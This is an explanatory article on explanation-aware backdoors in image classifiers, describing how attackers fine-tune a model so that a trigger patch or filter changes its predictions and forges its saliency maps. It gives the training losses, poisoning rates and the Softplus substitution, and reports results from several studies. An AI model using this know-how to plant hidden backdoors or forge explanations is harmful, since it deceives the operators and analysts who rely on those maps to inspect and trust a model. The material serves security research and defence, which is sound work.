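# Backdoors That Alter a Model's Explanations When Triggered

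## Saliency explanations, backdoors and the attacker's position

An explanation-aware backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. With the trigger present, the attacker controls the explanation of the model's decision, and often the decision as well. The explanation may point to false evidence, or it may stay the same as it would be without the trigger while the decision changes. Most of these explanations are heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered for its classification. Without the trigger, both the classifications and the heat maps look like those of an untampered model. Research on these backdoors combines two older lines of work in machine-learning security, on backdoors that alter predictions and on the manipulation of explanation methods.

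*Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) reports a test of a manipulated image classifier on a small photograph of a dog. The classifier gave "dog" a score of 1.000, and the heat map was brightest over the dog's head. Adding a white, black-bordered square of four by four pixels to the corner of the photograph lowered the score for "dog" to 0.000 and raised the score for "automobile" to 1.000, but the heat map stayed on the dog's head. In a comparison model with an ordinary backdoor, which alters only the prediction, the heat map highlighted the square, which would have given an analyst a reason to be suspicious. With the manipulated classifier, the only clue in the heat map is that it highlights a dog's head as evidence for an automobile.

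### How a saliency map comes about

A neural network classifier f has parameters θ, which are its weights and biases. Given an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, it computes a score f_c(x; θ) for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. An explanation method h uses the same input and parameters to compute a list of relevance scores h(x; θ), typically one per pixel. These scores form a saliency map when drawn as a coloured overlay on the image.

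The expression x ⊕ T stands for the input x with the trigger T added. For a patch such as the white square, adding the trigger means overwriting some pixels:

x ⊕ T = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v

The mask m is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, v holds the patch's colours, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. Other triggers shift every pixel by a fixed amount or blend the whole input with a reference picture. One early attack, which altered only predictions, used an image of Hello Kitty.

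Plain gradients are the simplest way to get a saliency map from a neural network. The relevance of pixel i is the size of the derivative of the winning class's score with respect to that pixel:

h(x; θ)ᵢ = | ∂f_c(x; θ) / ∂xᵢ |

A large value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The score is the network's raw output, before its conversion into a probability. In a colour image each pixel has three channels, so the method keeps the largest of the three values and then scales the whole map to run from 0 to 1. For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere and describes the model completely. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, and the maps tend to be scattered specks with little visible structure. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, points out that the gradient measures sensitivity, which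 is not the same as relevance.

Grad-CAM takes its information from deeper inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of activation maps, each a coarse grid of numbers that records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps a₁, a₂, … from a late layer, normally the last one that preserves the picture's spatial layout. It gives each map a weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over the map's N grid positions, then adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the input:

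wₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂f_c(x; θ) / ∂aₖᵢ

h(x; θ) = upscale( Σₖ wₖ aₖ )

The result is a smooth blob, much easier to read than a gradient map. It also depends on the class. For one photograph of a dog and a cat, Noppel shows a map for "labrador" that covers the dog and one for "tabby cat" that covers the cat.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output. The class score is the total relevance, and the method hands it back through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. In the basic rule, neuron j receives

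Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼ wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ ) · Rₖ

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that k already holds. If k holds a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Nothing disappears on the way, so every layer's relevances add up to the same total, and the shares that reach the pixels form the map. The experiments of 2023 used a hybrid, Relevance-CAM, which takes Grad-CAM's activation maps and weights them with propagated relevances in place of gradients. That is why the results labelled "propagation" in those experiments look so much like Grad-CAM's.

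Three other methods come up often. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input, to measure how much each pixel contributed to the difference in score. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how far the score drops. LIME divides the image into segments, greys out random selections of them, and queries the model on the resulting variants (about 2,000 by default). It then fits a linear model to the outputs, and the weights of this linear model estimate how much each segment raises or lowers the probability of the class. Occlusion and LIME are black-box methods because they need only the model's outputs, while the other methods are white-box and need its internals.

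All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that the explanation is calculated separately after the prediction, using the same parameters. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* (2024), a systematization of research on attacks against explanations, identifies this separation as the weakness an attacker can exploit. Because the explanation can diverge from what the network actually computed, an attacker can try to manipulate the prediction and the explanation separately.

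### Ordinary backdoors and why heat maps expose them

Models sometimes rely on the wrong features by accident. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used saliency maps to find that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, which appeared on many of the horse pictures in the training data. With an ordinary backdoor, an attacker causes this kind of error deliberately.

The standard backdoor attack is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues first described in 2017. The attacker stamps a trigger patch on a fraction of the training images, changes their labels to a target class t, and trains the network on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The network learns the normal task from the clean images. In the poisoned images, only the trigger predicts the label, so training makes it strong evidence for t. The finished model classifies clean inputs correctly and assigns nearly any input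 with the trigger to t.

Two numbers measure how well the attack has worked. Accuracy on clean inputs should match that of a normal model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class t. The success rate excludes inputs from t because a correct answer on them would look like a success for the attacker.

Testing on held-out data does not reveal such a backdoor, since the test images lack the trigger. The horse watermark, by contrast, recurs in the data, so a large enough sample will contain it. The attacker decides when the trigger appears, and may use it once or never.

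Saliency maps looked like a remedy because the model's decision depends on the patch. Small changes to the patch's pixels can move the score for t, so gradients there tend to be large. Grad-CAM gives high weights to the internal channels that respond to the patch, and these are active only where the patch sits. Relevance propagation sends much of the class score back through the same channels. Occlusion and LIME cover the patch, which makes the score for t collapse. Noppel cites several studies in which explanations highlighted triggers. SentiNet and Februus, two defences from 2020, used this effect to check incoming images automatically.

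People also use the maps. Noppel recounts an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which 410 participants picked mushrooms in a virtual forest and decided, with advice from an AI app, whether to eat them. Participants who also saw Grad-CAM maps were better at judging when to trust the app, but those maps were genuine. Noppel argues that explanations an attacker can forge may leave a system more vulnerable than having none, because operators tend to accept a plausible picture without further scrutiny. The case for checking inputs by their heat maps therefore assumes that nobody has chosen the parameters θ to manipulate those maps.

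### What the attacker controls

Explanation-aware backdoors drop that assumption. The attacker in these studies either runs the training or replaces a finished model with a manipulated one with parameters θ̃. The attacker must keep the architecture the victim expects and changes only the parameters. To do this, the attacker fine-tunes a well-trained model with a loss that scores explanations as well as predictions.

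Noppel and colleagues justify this position by pointing to the cost of training modern models, which has made it common to outsource the work to outside platforms. A company that runs models as a service could plant a dormant backdoor without its clients' knowledge. An attacker could also publish or sell a manipulated model online, or break into an existing deployment and swap the model file. The project page for *Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, by Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, links to a public implementation of the technique. This attacker cannot reach an organisation that trains its own model on its own machines with data it trusts, except by breaking in.

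Access to the training data alone is much less useful to an attacker, at least against white-box explanations. Noppel describes a 2024 master's thesis that tried to plant an explanation-aware backdoor purely by poisoning the data. The method altered every training batch, using around 100 optimisation steps for each, so that the victim's normal training would move the weights where the attacker wanted them. It worked in some settings, but a different graphics card or batch order was enough to prevent the attack, and random data augmentation, a routine part of training, substantially weakened it. Noppel calls the method neither efficient nor stable. The attacks on white-box methods therefore require control of the training process, and their reported success depends on it.

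The manipulated model must also survive inspection before anyone deploys it. Noppel and Wressnegger give two ways to state this condition. The weaker one concerns accuracy on test data:

acc(θ) − acc(θ̃) ≤ ε

Here θ is a normally trained reference model and ε is a small tolerance. The manipulated model may make different mistakes from the reference as long as it does not make many more. The stricter condition, agreement, requires the two models to give the same prediction, right or wrong, on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Agreement matters when the attacker replaces a model that is already in use and whose behavior its operators know.

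Explanations on clean inputs must also avoid raising suspicion. Noppel recommends that the attacker make them imitate a normally trained model's explanations, even where human experts have marked the truly relevant regions, because a map that matched the experts' markings too well could reveal the manipulation. Spotting small deviations would take a trustworthy reference model, which a victim who has outsourced the training usually does not have.

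The attacker also needs to know which explanation method the victim will use, because the training targets that method's output. This is perhaps the weakest part of the attacker's position, since a defender can keep the choice secret or change it later, and fooling one method does not usually fool another. But a few methods dominate, at least in research. In February 2026 Noppel counted 36,871 citations for the Grad-CAM paper and 30,255 for LIME, against 10,879 for plain gradients and 6,468 for relevance propagation. Grad-CAM would be a reasonable guess, and an attacker can train against several methods at once.

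Finally, the attacker must be able to put the trigger on an input when the model is in use. This is often easy: an attacker can put a sticker on a traffic sign that a camera will see, and whoever submits a file to a malware scanner controls its contents. Less obviously, the attacker can add the trigger through the software that prepares inputs for the model, or through a sensor that someone tampered with before delivery. Most of the attack's computation happens earlier, during training, and stamping a fixed pattern on an input takes almost none.

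In an explanation-aware backdoor, the attacker chooses the model's parameters but leaves the explanation software unchanged, so the victim computes the misleading map with a correct tool. Noppel and Wressnegger treat the stronger attacker, who controls the whole system and can report any convenient explanation, as a separate case. This attacker's typical aim is fairwashing, where the operator of a biased model passes it off as fair.

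### Three types of attack

When the trigger is present, an attacker can alter the prediction, the explanation or both. Noppel and colleagues named these three attacks in 2023, and the 2024 systematization introduced more descriptive names, which Noppel's thesis also uses.

| Name since 2024 | Name in 2023 | Without the trigger | Prediction with the trigger | Explanation with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
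| Prediction-preserving attack | Fooling | Correct prediction, normal explanation | Still correct | The attacker's target explanation |
| Dual attack | Red herring | Correct prediction, normal explanation | The attacker's class | A misleading target explanation |
| Explanation-preserving attack | Full disguise | Correct prediction, normal explanation | The attacker's class | The explanation that the clean input would have had |

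The dog with the square in the corner is an example of an explanation-preserving attack. This kind of attack is the most demanding of the three in one respect, because the target explanation is different for each input. Every triggered picture has to produce the same map as its own clean version. In the simplest prediction-preserving and dual attacks, all triggered inputs share one target, such as a bright square in a fixed place.

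Which type of attack is useful depends on who reads the explanation and what they expect to see. For photographs, keeping the original map is the obvious choice, because a heat map over the main object rarely raises questions. Noppel and colleagues consider the same strategy practically worthless for malware detection, because the explanation would still list a malicious app's malicious features even though the scanner called the app harmless. A dual attack that makes the explanation list harmless features suits that setting better. The prediction-preserving attack leaves the decision correct, but it can still lead an analyst who wants to know the reasons for the decision to investigate features that had nothing to do with it.

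## How a trigger is made to control the explanation

To control the explanation, the attacker has to change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Relabelling training images, as in an ordinary backdoor, is not enough. Noppel and colleagues add one term to the loss, the distance between the model's current explanation map and the attacker's target map. Most of the method then consists of choosing a target map for every training sample. Noppel uses the same objective in his 2026 thesis.

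### One loss, three attacks

The attacker starts from a well-trained model with parameters θ_orig. In the main 2023 experiments, the model was ResNet20, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The attacker adds m samples containing the trigger to the n clean training samples. The poisoning rate, m/(n + m), was 0.5 in the experiments, so there was one triggered sample for every clean one.

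Each sample x has a label y and a target explanation r_x. Fine-tuning begins at θ_orig and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the sum, over all n + m samples, of

L(x, y; θ) = (1 − λ) · CE(x, y; θ) + λ · dsim(h(x; θ), r_x)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label y. dsim measures how much the model's current map differs from the target. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the loss depends only on the labels, as in an ordinary backdoor, and at λ = 1 it depends only on the maps. Because the two terms have different scales, λ has no obvious default, so Noppel and colleagues searched over a grid of values for λ and the learning rate. They chose λ = 0.8 for their Android malware classifier.

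All three attacks treat clean samples the same way. Their label is the true class, and their target explanation is h(x; θ_orig), the map that the original model produces for them. Without this target, fine-tuning could distort the maps of ordinary inputs. The attacker can calculate these maps before fine-tuning because θ_orig does not change.

The attacks differ only in the label and the target explanation of the triggered samples. In the table, r̃ is a fixed map the attacker chooses, and x* is the input before the trigger is added.

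| Attack | Label of a triggered sample | Target explanation of a triggered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | True class | r̃ |
| Dual | Attacker's class | r̃ |
| Explanation-preserving | Attacker's class | h(x*; θ_orig) |

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) gives the losses for three attacks. The loss for the dual attack differs from the prediction-preserving loss only in the label, and from the explanation-preserving loss only in the explanation map.

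The explanation-preserving attack takes its target from the input without the trigger. This matters because a patch with sharp edges can disturb the gradient and propagation maps even of a model without a backdoor, and a network trained to reproduce the map of the triggered image would reproduce those disturbances too. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022), which describes an early version of the method, defines the target as the original model's map for x, which leaves open whether x includes the trigger. The 2023 paper specifies x*, the input without the trigger.

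Other choices of r_x give variants of the same attacks. With several triggers, the attacker divides the triggered samples into groups and assigns each group its own r̃. The target can also be an inversion of the original map, 1 − h(x*; θ_orig), so that whatever the original model marked as relevant becomes irrelevant and vice versa. An exact inversion would look odd on a photograph. It is more useful to the attacker when an analyst reads only the ten most relevant features, since none of the right ones would be among them.

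In each training step, the network computes its scores for a batch of samples, 32 in these experiments, and the explanation method computes a map for each sample from the same parameters. The loss compares the scores with the labels and the maps with their targets. Gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Noppel and colleagues allowed at most 100 passes through the data and reduced the learning rate after each. They stopped earlier depending on how accuracy and dissimilarity, on both clean and triggered samples, had changed over the last four passes.

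### Measuring the distance between two maps

The dissimilarity function has to be differentiable so that gradient descent can reduce it, but it does not have to be a distance in the strict mathematical sense. The experiments used two functions, each to train separate models.

Mean squared error compares the maps pixel by pixel. For two maps r and q with d pixels,

MSE(r, q) = (1/d) Σᵢ (rᵢ − qᵢ)²

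The mean squared error between two maps depends on how they are scaled. Noppel and colleagues subtract each map's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which removes differences in overall brightness that a viewer would not see in a rescaled heat map. The error between two maps scaled this way is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their pixels. Identical maps therefore score 0, unrelated maps score about 2, and a map and its exact negative score 4.

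The other function builds on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004 to predict how similar two images look to people. It multiplies three comparisons: of the average brightness, of the contrast, and of the structure, meaning how closely bright and dark areas coincide. With means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, the product is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

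C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. Structural dissimilarity turns the index round, so that lower means closer, as with the squared error:

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM)/2

A distance of 0.1 on one measure is not comparable to 0.1 on the other, and neither measure shows that a person would accept the false map as the intended one. Some researchers count every map below a threshold as a success, which gives a convenient percentage. Noppel and colleagues considered any such threshold subjective, so they reported the distances and showed example maps next to them.

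### Separate losses for clean and triggered images

Before this work, Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, had already put saliency maps into the loss of a backdoor attack. They leave all labels as they are, so their attack is purely prediction-preserving. It uses one loss for clean images and another for triggered ones:

L_clean = (γ · CE + α · MSE(h(x; θ), h(x; θ_orig))) / (α + γ + 1)

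L_triggered = (γ · CE + L_p) / (α + γ + 1)

Training draws images at random from the mixed set and applies the corresponding loss to each. In these losses, γ weights correct classification and α weights preserving the maps of clean images. The term L_p implements the attack.

In the targeted version, L_p is the mean squared error between the current map and a fixed one that is bright along the edges of the picture and dark inside. Fang and Choromanska chose the edges because the object is unlikely to be there. With this L_p and α = 1, their two losses match the single loss of Noppel and colleagues, apart from a constant factor, if λ = 1/(1 + γ). Fang and Choromanska's version also lets the attacker choose α. In their attacks on single explanation methods, α ranged from 0.5 to 100 and was mostly well above 1, so keeping a clean map intact usually had more weight than planting a false one.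 In Noppel and colleagues' later formulation, an attacker could get a similar effect only by changing the share of triggered samples.

Their non-targeted version does not prescribe a false map at all. It takes the k pixels that scored highest in the original model's map, a set J, and makes the loss grow with their current scores:

L_p = Σ_{i ∈ J} h(x; θ)ᵢ²

Fang and Choromanska scale every map to run from 0 to 1, so the network cannot reduce this loss by darkening the whole map. Some pixel always has the value 1, and the loss is small only if the brightest areas lie outside J. Their location can vary from image to image. This may be an advantage for an attacker over a fixed target, since an analyst who saw the same bright frame on two unrelated pictures would have reason to doubt the tool.

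Each "pixel" in this loss covers many image pixels. Fang and Choromanska found it difficult to train on full-resolution maps, which two of the methods they attacked produce. These are plain gradients and VisualBackProp, which combines activation maps from successive layers without using gradients. They averaged these 224 × 224-pixel maps over blocks 16 or 32 pixels wide, leaving a grid of 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells. Grad-CAM maps are already coarse. The attacks suppressed between 3 and 10 cells. On the 7 × 7 grid, that is a modest part of the image, but it may well contain the object.

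They judged success using thresholds on L_p. They chose these separately for each network and explanation method by watching how the maps changed during training and deciding at what loss the change looked sufficient. The thresholds were between 0.08 and 0.35. The success rates therefore depend partly on visual judgement and are hard to compare across methods.

Fang and Choromanska also swapped the two losses. The model then shows altered maps on ordinary images and correct ones only when the trigger is present. They suggest using such a trigger as a key to restrict the explanations to selected users.

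### Why training needs a smooth activation function

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to each parameter. For the dissimilarity term, this means knowing how the map responds, that is, ∂h(x; θ)/∂θ. A plain-gradient map is already a derivative of the score, so its own derivative is a second one:

∂h(x; θ)/∂θ = ∂²f(x; θ)/∂x ∂θ

The formula leaves out the absolute value for simplicity. Software can calculate the expression by working backwards through the network twice. The first pass goes from the score to the pixels to get the map. The second goes from the loss through that whole calculation to the parameters.

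The activation function causes the difficulty. Most image networks use ReLU(z) = max(0, z), whose slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. Its second derivative is therefore 0 everywhere except at z = 0, where it does not exist.

A network with a single unit, f(x) = v · ReLU(wx + b), shows the consequence. The gradient with respect to x is v · w when the unit is on (wx + b > 0) and 0 when it is off. Moving the bias b far enough would switch the unit on or off for some inputs and so change their maps. This kind of change is useful to an attacker because a unit that is on only when the trigger is present can alter the map only then. But a tiny change in b leaves the gradient unchanged at almost every input. The derivative of the map with respect to b is therefore zero at those inputs, so gradient descent on the dissimilarity term does not move b.

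The weights v and w still receive a signal while the unit is on, so ReLU hinders the training without blocking it, which fits the results from 2020. The training procedure that Fang and Choromanska describe does not replace ReLU, and their attack on plain gradients worked, though less reliably than the one on Grad-CAM. The speckled look of gradient maps may explain some of that difference.

Noppel and colleagues replace ReLU during fine-tuning with a smooth function called Softplus:

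softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of Softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is positive everywhere, with a maximum of β/4 at z = 0. In the example above, a small change in b now changes the map slightly, and gradient descent can follow that change. The parameter β sets how closely the curve follows ReLU. At β = 8, the value used in the experiments, the two functions differ by at most 0.087, at z = 0, and by less than 0.0001 once z reaches 1. A larger β would bring them closer but would narrow the band around the kink where the second derivative is large enough to be useful. Other smooth functions, such as GELU and SiLU, could be used instead.

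After fine-tuning, the attacker puts ReLU back to restore the expected architecture. All the reported predictions and maps come from the network with ReLU. In experiments, maps trained with the smooth function persist after the switch, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

The other explanation methods depend on second derivatives to differing degrees. Grad-CAM weights its activation maps by gradients, so the problem arises if more ReLU layers lie between those maps and the output. In many residual networks, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the maps, so the Grad-CAM weights are constants taken from the linear layer. Relevance propagation needs only multiplication, addition and division, which are all differentiable, so the loss remains easy to compute.

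To find where in the network the planted behaviour is stored, Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked models with clean ones layer by layer, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two layers match. Their networks contained batch normalisation, a common type of layer that standardises each channel of the activation maps and then applies a learned scale and shift. Fine-tuning changed the weights of every layer in these networks only slightly. When the researchers froze the scales and shifts, the other weights changed more, and they changed most in networks without any batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues conclude that the scales and shifts hold part of the backdoor. This is plausible because a channel's shift acts on its units just as the bias b does in the example above. However, the attacks also succeeded on networks without batch normalisation, so the backdoor does not require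 these parameters.

### Why a prediction does not fix its explanation

The training objective assumes that a network can have a given prediction and almost any explanation at the same time. A constructed example, which comes from none of the papers, shows how this can be. A model has two ordinary features, x1 and x2, and a third input, t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Its score is

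s = x1 − 10 · [ReLU(4t − 1) − ReLU(4t − 2)]

The model predicts class A if s is positive and class B otherwise. The bracket is a smoothed switch that is 0 up to t = 0.25, rises to 1 at t = 0.5, and stays at 1 for larger t.

For an input with x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the bracket is 0 without the trigger, so s = 3 and the model predicts A. With the trigger, the bracket is 3 − 2 = 1, so s = −7 and the model predicts B. The gradient with respect to (x1, x2, t) is (1, 0, 0) without the trigger. With the trigger, both ReLU units are on and each has a slope of 4 in t, so the slopes cancel and the gradient is still (1, 0, 0). The saliency map therefore attributes everything to x1 in both cases, which makes the backdoor explanation-preserving.

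The trigger has a large effect but no gradient because the score falls only between t = 0.25 and t = 0.5. Inputs take only two values of t, both outside that range, and the function is flat in t at each of them.

To plant false evidence as well, the attacker adds another term to the score:

ReLU(5 · x2 + 10t − 9) − ReLU(10t − 9)

At x2 = 0 the two parts are equal, so both scores are unchanged. Without the trigger both units are off, and the gradient is still (1, 0, 0). With the trigger both are on, and their slopes in t cancel, but the first unit adds a slope of 5 in x2, so the gradient becomes (1, 5, 0). After scaling, this dual attack makes x2 by far the brightest feature in the map, although x2 is 0 and contributed nothing to the score.

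| Quantity at x1 = 3, x2 = 0 | First model | Model with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Score without and with the trigger | 3 and −7 | 3 and −7 |
| Gradient without the trigger | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Gradient with the trigger | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 5, 0) |
| Integrated gradients with the trigger, from zero | (3, 0, −10) | (3, 0, −10) |
| Change in score on removing the trigger | 10 | 10 |

The remaining attack uses a model that keeps the added term but drops the original switch. The model's score is 3 with or without the trigger. The trigger changes only the gradient, from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 5, 0), as in a prediction-preserving attack.

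The gradient correctly measures sensitivity in all of these models. With the trigger present, raising x2 a little would raise the score five times as much.

Integrated gradients give a different answer because they take in the whole path from the baseline x′ to the input. As a formula, the relevance of feature i is

h(x; θ)ᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + u(x − x′); θ)/∂xᵢ du

With zero as the baseline, the path runs from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 1). A quarter of it lies in the steep part of the switch, where the slope in t is −40, so t receives −10. The feature x1 receives 3 and x2 receives 0. These relevances sum to −7, the difference in score between the input and the baseline. The general rule that relevances must add up to a difference between two values of the function is called completeness. Noppel notes that many recent proofs about the robustness of explanations rely on it. Occlusion compares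 two function values directly, and removing t changes s from −7 to 3. Both methods expose the trigger in both models.

A prediction depends on the function's value at the input, and that value does not determine the gradient, which is the slope there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so each class score has 3,072 slopes. During training, the labels constrain the scores but leave the attacker's other loss term mostly free to shape the slopes. An explanation method that compares function values leaves the attacker less room, since a trigger that changes the prediction must change the score somewhere between the baseline and the input.

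Less room is still some room, because completeness fixes the total and not who receives it. Suppose that the trigger reverses the effect of x1 instead of subtracting 10:

s = x1 · (1 − (10/3) · G(t))

Here G rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.1 and stays at 1. The scores are again 3 and −7. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline now give (−6.5, 0, −0.5), which still add up to −7 but put nearly all of the relevance on x1. Removing t still changes the score by 10, so occlusion finds this trigger. Occlusion would miss two triggers that were each sufficient alone, because removing one would not change the score.

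The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. If integrated gradients uses a black image as the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for the twelve black border pixels of the square trigger used in 2023. The method would then give those pixels no relevance, however the network used them, and only the trigger's four white pixels could appear in the map.

These models have three input variables and weights set by hand. They show that functions with the required properties exist, but not that fine-tuning will find one in a network with many thousands of parameters while keeping the network accurate on thousands of clean images. The models also deal with one input at a time, whereas a backdoor has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen. Only experiments on trained networks can settle either point.

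The switch also doesn't explain why attacks on Grad-CAM and relevance propagation work. Relevance propagation would reveal the switch, because the two hidden units contribute −30 and +20 to the score, and t receives the net −10 if the biases take no share. Attacks on these methods probably exploit the network's freedom to move a signal to a different location. Each cell in a late activation map draws on a large part of the image, so a network can carry the signal from a patch in the corner to a cell over the dog's head. That cell's activation then raises the score for "automobile", and the heat map highlights the head.

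## Triggers that plant a false explanation

The simplest backdoors that plant a false explanation leave the prediction correct.

### A backdoor wired by hand

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, built such a backdoor without any training by adding components to VGG-16, a convolutional network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. Grad-CAM explains this network by adding up 512 weighted activation maps of 14 × 14 cells. The researchers added a 513th map that dominates the sum whenever a small smiley sticker appears in the picture.

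The extra map comes from a detector, a single filter whose weights copy the smiley's pixels. Its output is zero unless it finds a smiley, and any output above zero is multiplied by a billion. A map of zeros adds nothing to Grad-CAM's sum, so pictures without a smiley keep their normal heat map.

Large activations are not quite enough, because Grad-CAM also weights each map by the gradient of the class score. The researchers therefore connected the extra map to the score through a sawtooth function:

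new score = old score + ε · frac(c · Σᵢ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ are the cells of the extra map, and frac keeps only the part of a number after the decimal point. With ε = 0.01, the addition never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is large, as in the constructed examples above. The slope is ε · c almost everywhere, which is 100 for c = 10,000. Every class receives the same addition, so the ranking of the classes cannot change.

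The original and manipulated networks both classified 71.6% of the ImageNet validation pictures correctly. With three smiley stickers placed at random on each picture, both scored 69.0%, so the stickers caused the loss. The false map almost exactly matched the intended one and highlighted the smileys, which had no influence on the classification. In this test, the false explanation therefore also revealed the trigger. Viering and colleagues point out that a different detector network could produce any other false map, but they did not test one.

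Anyone who looks at the code or a diagram of this network would notice the extra branch. Viering and colleagues name this as the main weakness of their method. They expected that an attacker could avoid adding a branch, because trained networks contain many redundant weights that could be repurposed.

Fang and Choromanska confirmed this a year later by training a backdoor into networks with unchanged architectures. They describe it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first backdoor attack on an interpretation system. That claim is too broad, because the smiley network, which they do not mention, already had a trigger and a false map. Their contribution was to show that training alone can plant such a backdoor and that it works on methods besides Grad-CAM. Noppel credits both papers with initial steps and notes that both tested only prediction-preserving attacks.

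### Bird photographs and chest X-rays

Fang and Choromanska used two image collections. The first contains photographs of 200 bird species, which they classified with two common networks, VGG19 and ResNet50. The second contains chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases, which they classified with a third network, DenseNet121.

Their triggers cover the whole picture. For the birds, the trigger is "Nashville", a popular photo filter that changes the colours. For the X-rays, it is a moiré pattern, the bands that often appear when someone photographs a screen. Neither looks like an attack, and both can occur by accident. This can help the attacker, because an innocent user may set off the backdoor without the attacker's involvement, but it can also hurt, because the victim's own test images may contain the trigger.

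The false map has a bright border in the targeted attack, while in the non-targeted attack it only has to avoid the originally relevant cells. The success rate is the share of triggered images whose attack loss L_p is below the threshold, and the clean-map rate is the share of clean images whose L_p is at or above the threshold. The table gives both rates in percent, with the targeted attack first.

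| Network | Explanation method | Success rate, targeted / non-targeted | Clean-map rate, targeted / non-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (birds) | Grad-CAM | 99.5 / 98.1 | 99.4 / 96.8 |
| VGG19 (birds) | Plain gradients | 79.1 / 59.6 | 94.6 / 95.0 |
| VGG19 (birds) | VisualBackProp | 99.7 / 96.4 | 92.1 / 92.9 |
| ResNet50 (birds) | Grad-CAM | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.8 / 99.4 |
| ResNet50 (birds) | Plain gradients | 43.5 / 47.1 | 90.7 / 90.7 |
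| ResNet50 (birds) | VisualBackProp | 99.9 / 77.3 | 98.5 / 97.7 |
| DenseNet121 (X-rays) | Grad-CAM | 83.7 / 88.0 | 99.9 / 91.3 |
| DenseNet121 (X-rays) | Plain gradients | 75.0 / 63.1 | 99.0 / 94.0 |
| DenseNet121 (X-rays) | VisualBackProp | 94.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

Plain gradients were the hardest explanations to manipulate on every network. On ResNet50, the targeted attack succeeded on almost every triggered image with Grad-CAM but on fewer than half with plain gradients.

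The clean-map rate counts a clean map as correct if it does not look attacked, even if it differs from the original model's map. In the targeted case, any map different enough from a bright border passes.

The photo filter makes birds harder to recognise even for an untampered network, so each attacked network's accuracy has to be compared with the original's on the same kind of photograph. The original ResNet50 was right on 81.7% of the ordinary photographs and 78.6% of the filtered ones. After the targeted attack on Grad-CAM, it scored 82.3% and 77.2%, so the backdoor barely changed its accuracy. The targeted attack on VisualBackProp reduced VGG19's accuracy more, from 80.6% to 74.4% on ordinary photographs and from 76.1% to 67.7% on filtered ones. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect might well reject that model. On the X-rays the losses were small. The area under the ROC curve, which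 is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.837 for the original network on clean images and never fell below 0.809 for an attacked one.

Fang and Choromanska also attacked all three explanation methods at once by adding up the attack terms for each. The success rate against plain gradients mostly rose, although combining the attacks might be expected to make each one harder. For the targeted attack on ResNet50, it rose from 43.5% to 95.7%. The exception was the targeted attack on VGG19, where it fell from 79.1% to 53.7%. They do not explain the rise. The changes that move a Grad-CAM map may also shift the gradients in the same direction, and training may find these changes more easily through Grad-CAM.

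One example without images uses a small network that predicts whether credit card customers will default. The trigger is a record in which education and marital status are both "unknown". For an ordinary record, the gradients marked the credit balance and payment history as the strongest indicators. With the trigger, they marked sex as the most important attribute. No success rates are given, but the example shows that missing entries on a form could serve as a trigger. Such a false explanation could make a lender's model look discriminatory.

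### Using the trigger as a key

Fang and Choromanska also tested the swapped losses, using the photo filter to trigger the correct map. In the targeted attack on Grad-CAM with ResNet50, Grad-CAM produced a false map for 99.7% of the ordinary photographs and a correct map for every filtered photograph.

Accuracy now dropped for users without the key. This ResNet50 classified 79.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, down from 81.7% for the original network. On filtered photographs, its accuracy was 81.4%, up from 78.6%, presumably because fine-tuning had included filtered pictures. In the worst case, VGG19 with VisualBackProp, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.6% to 68.8%.

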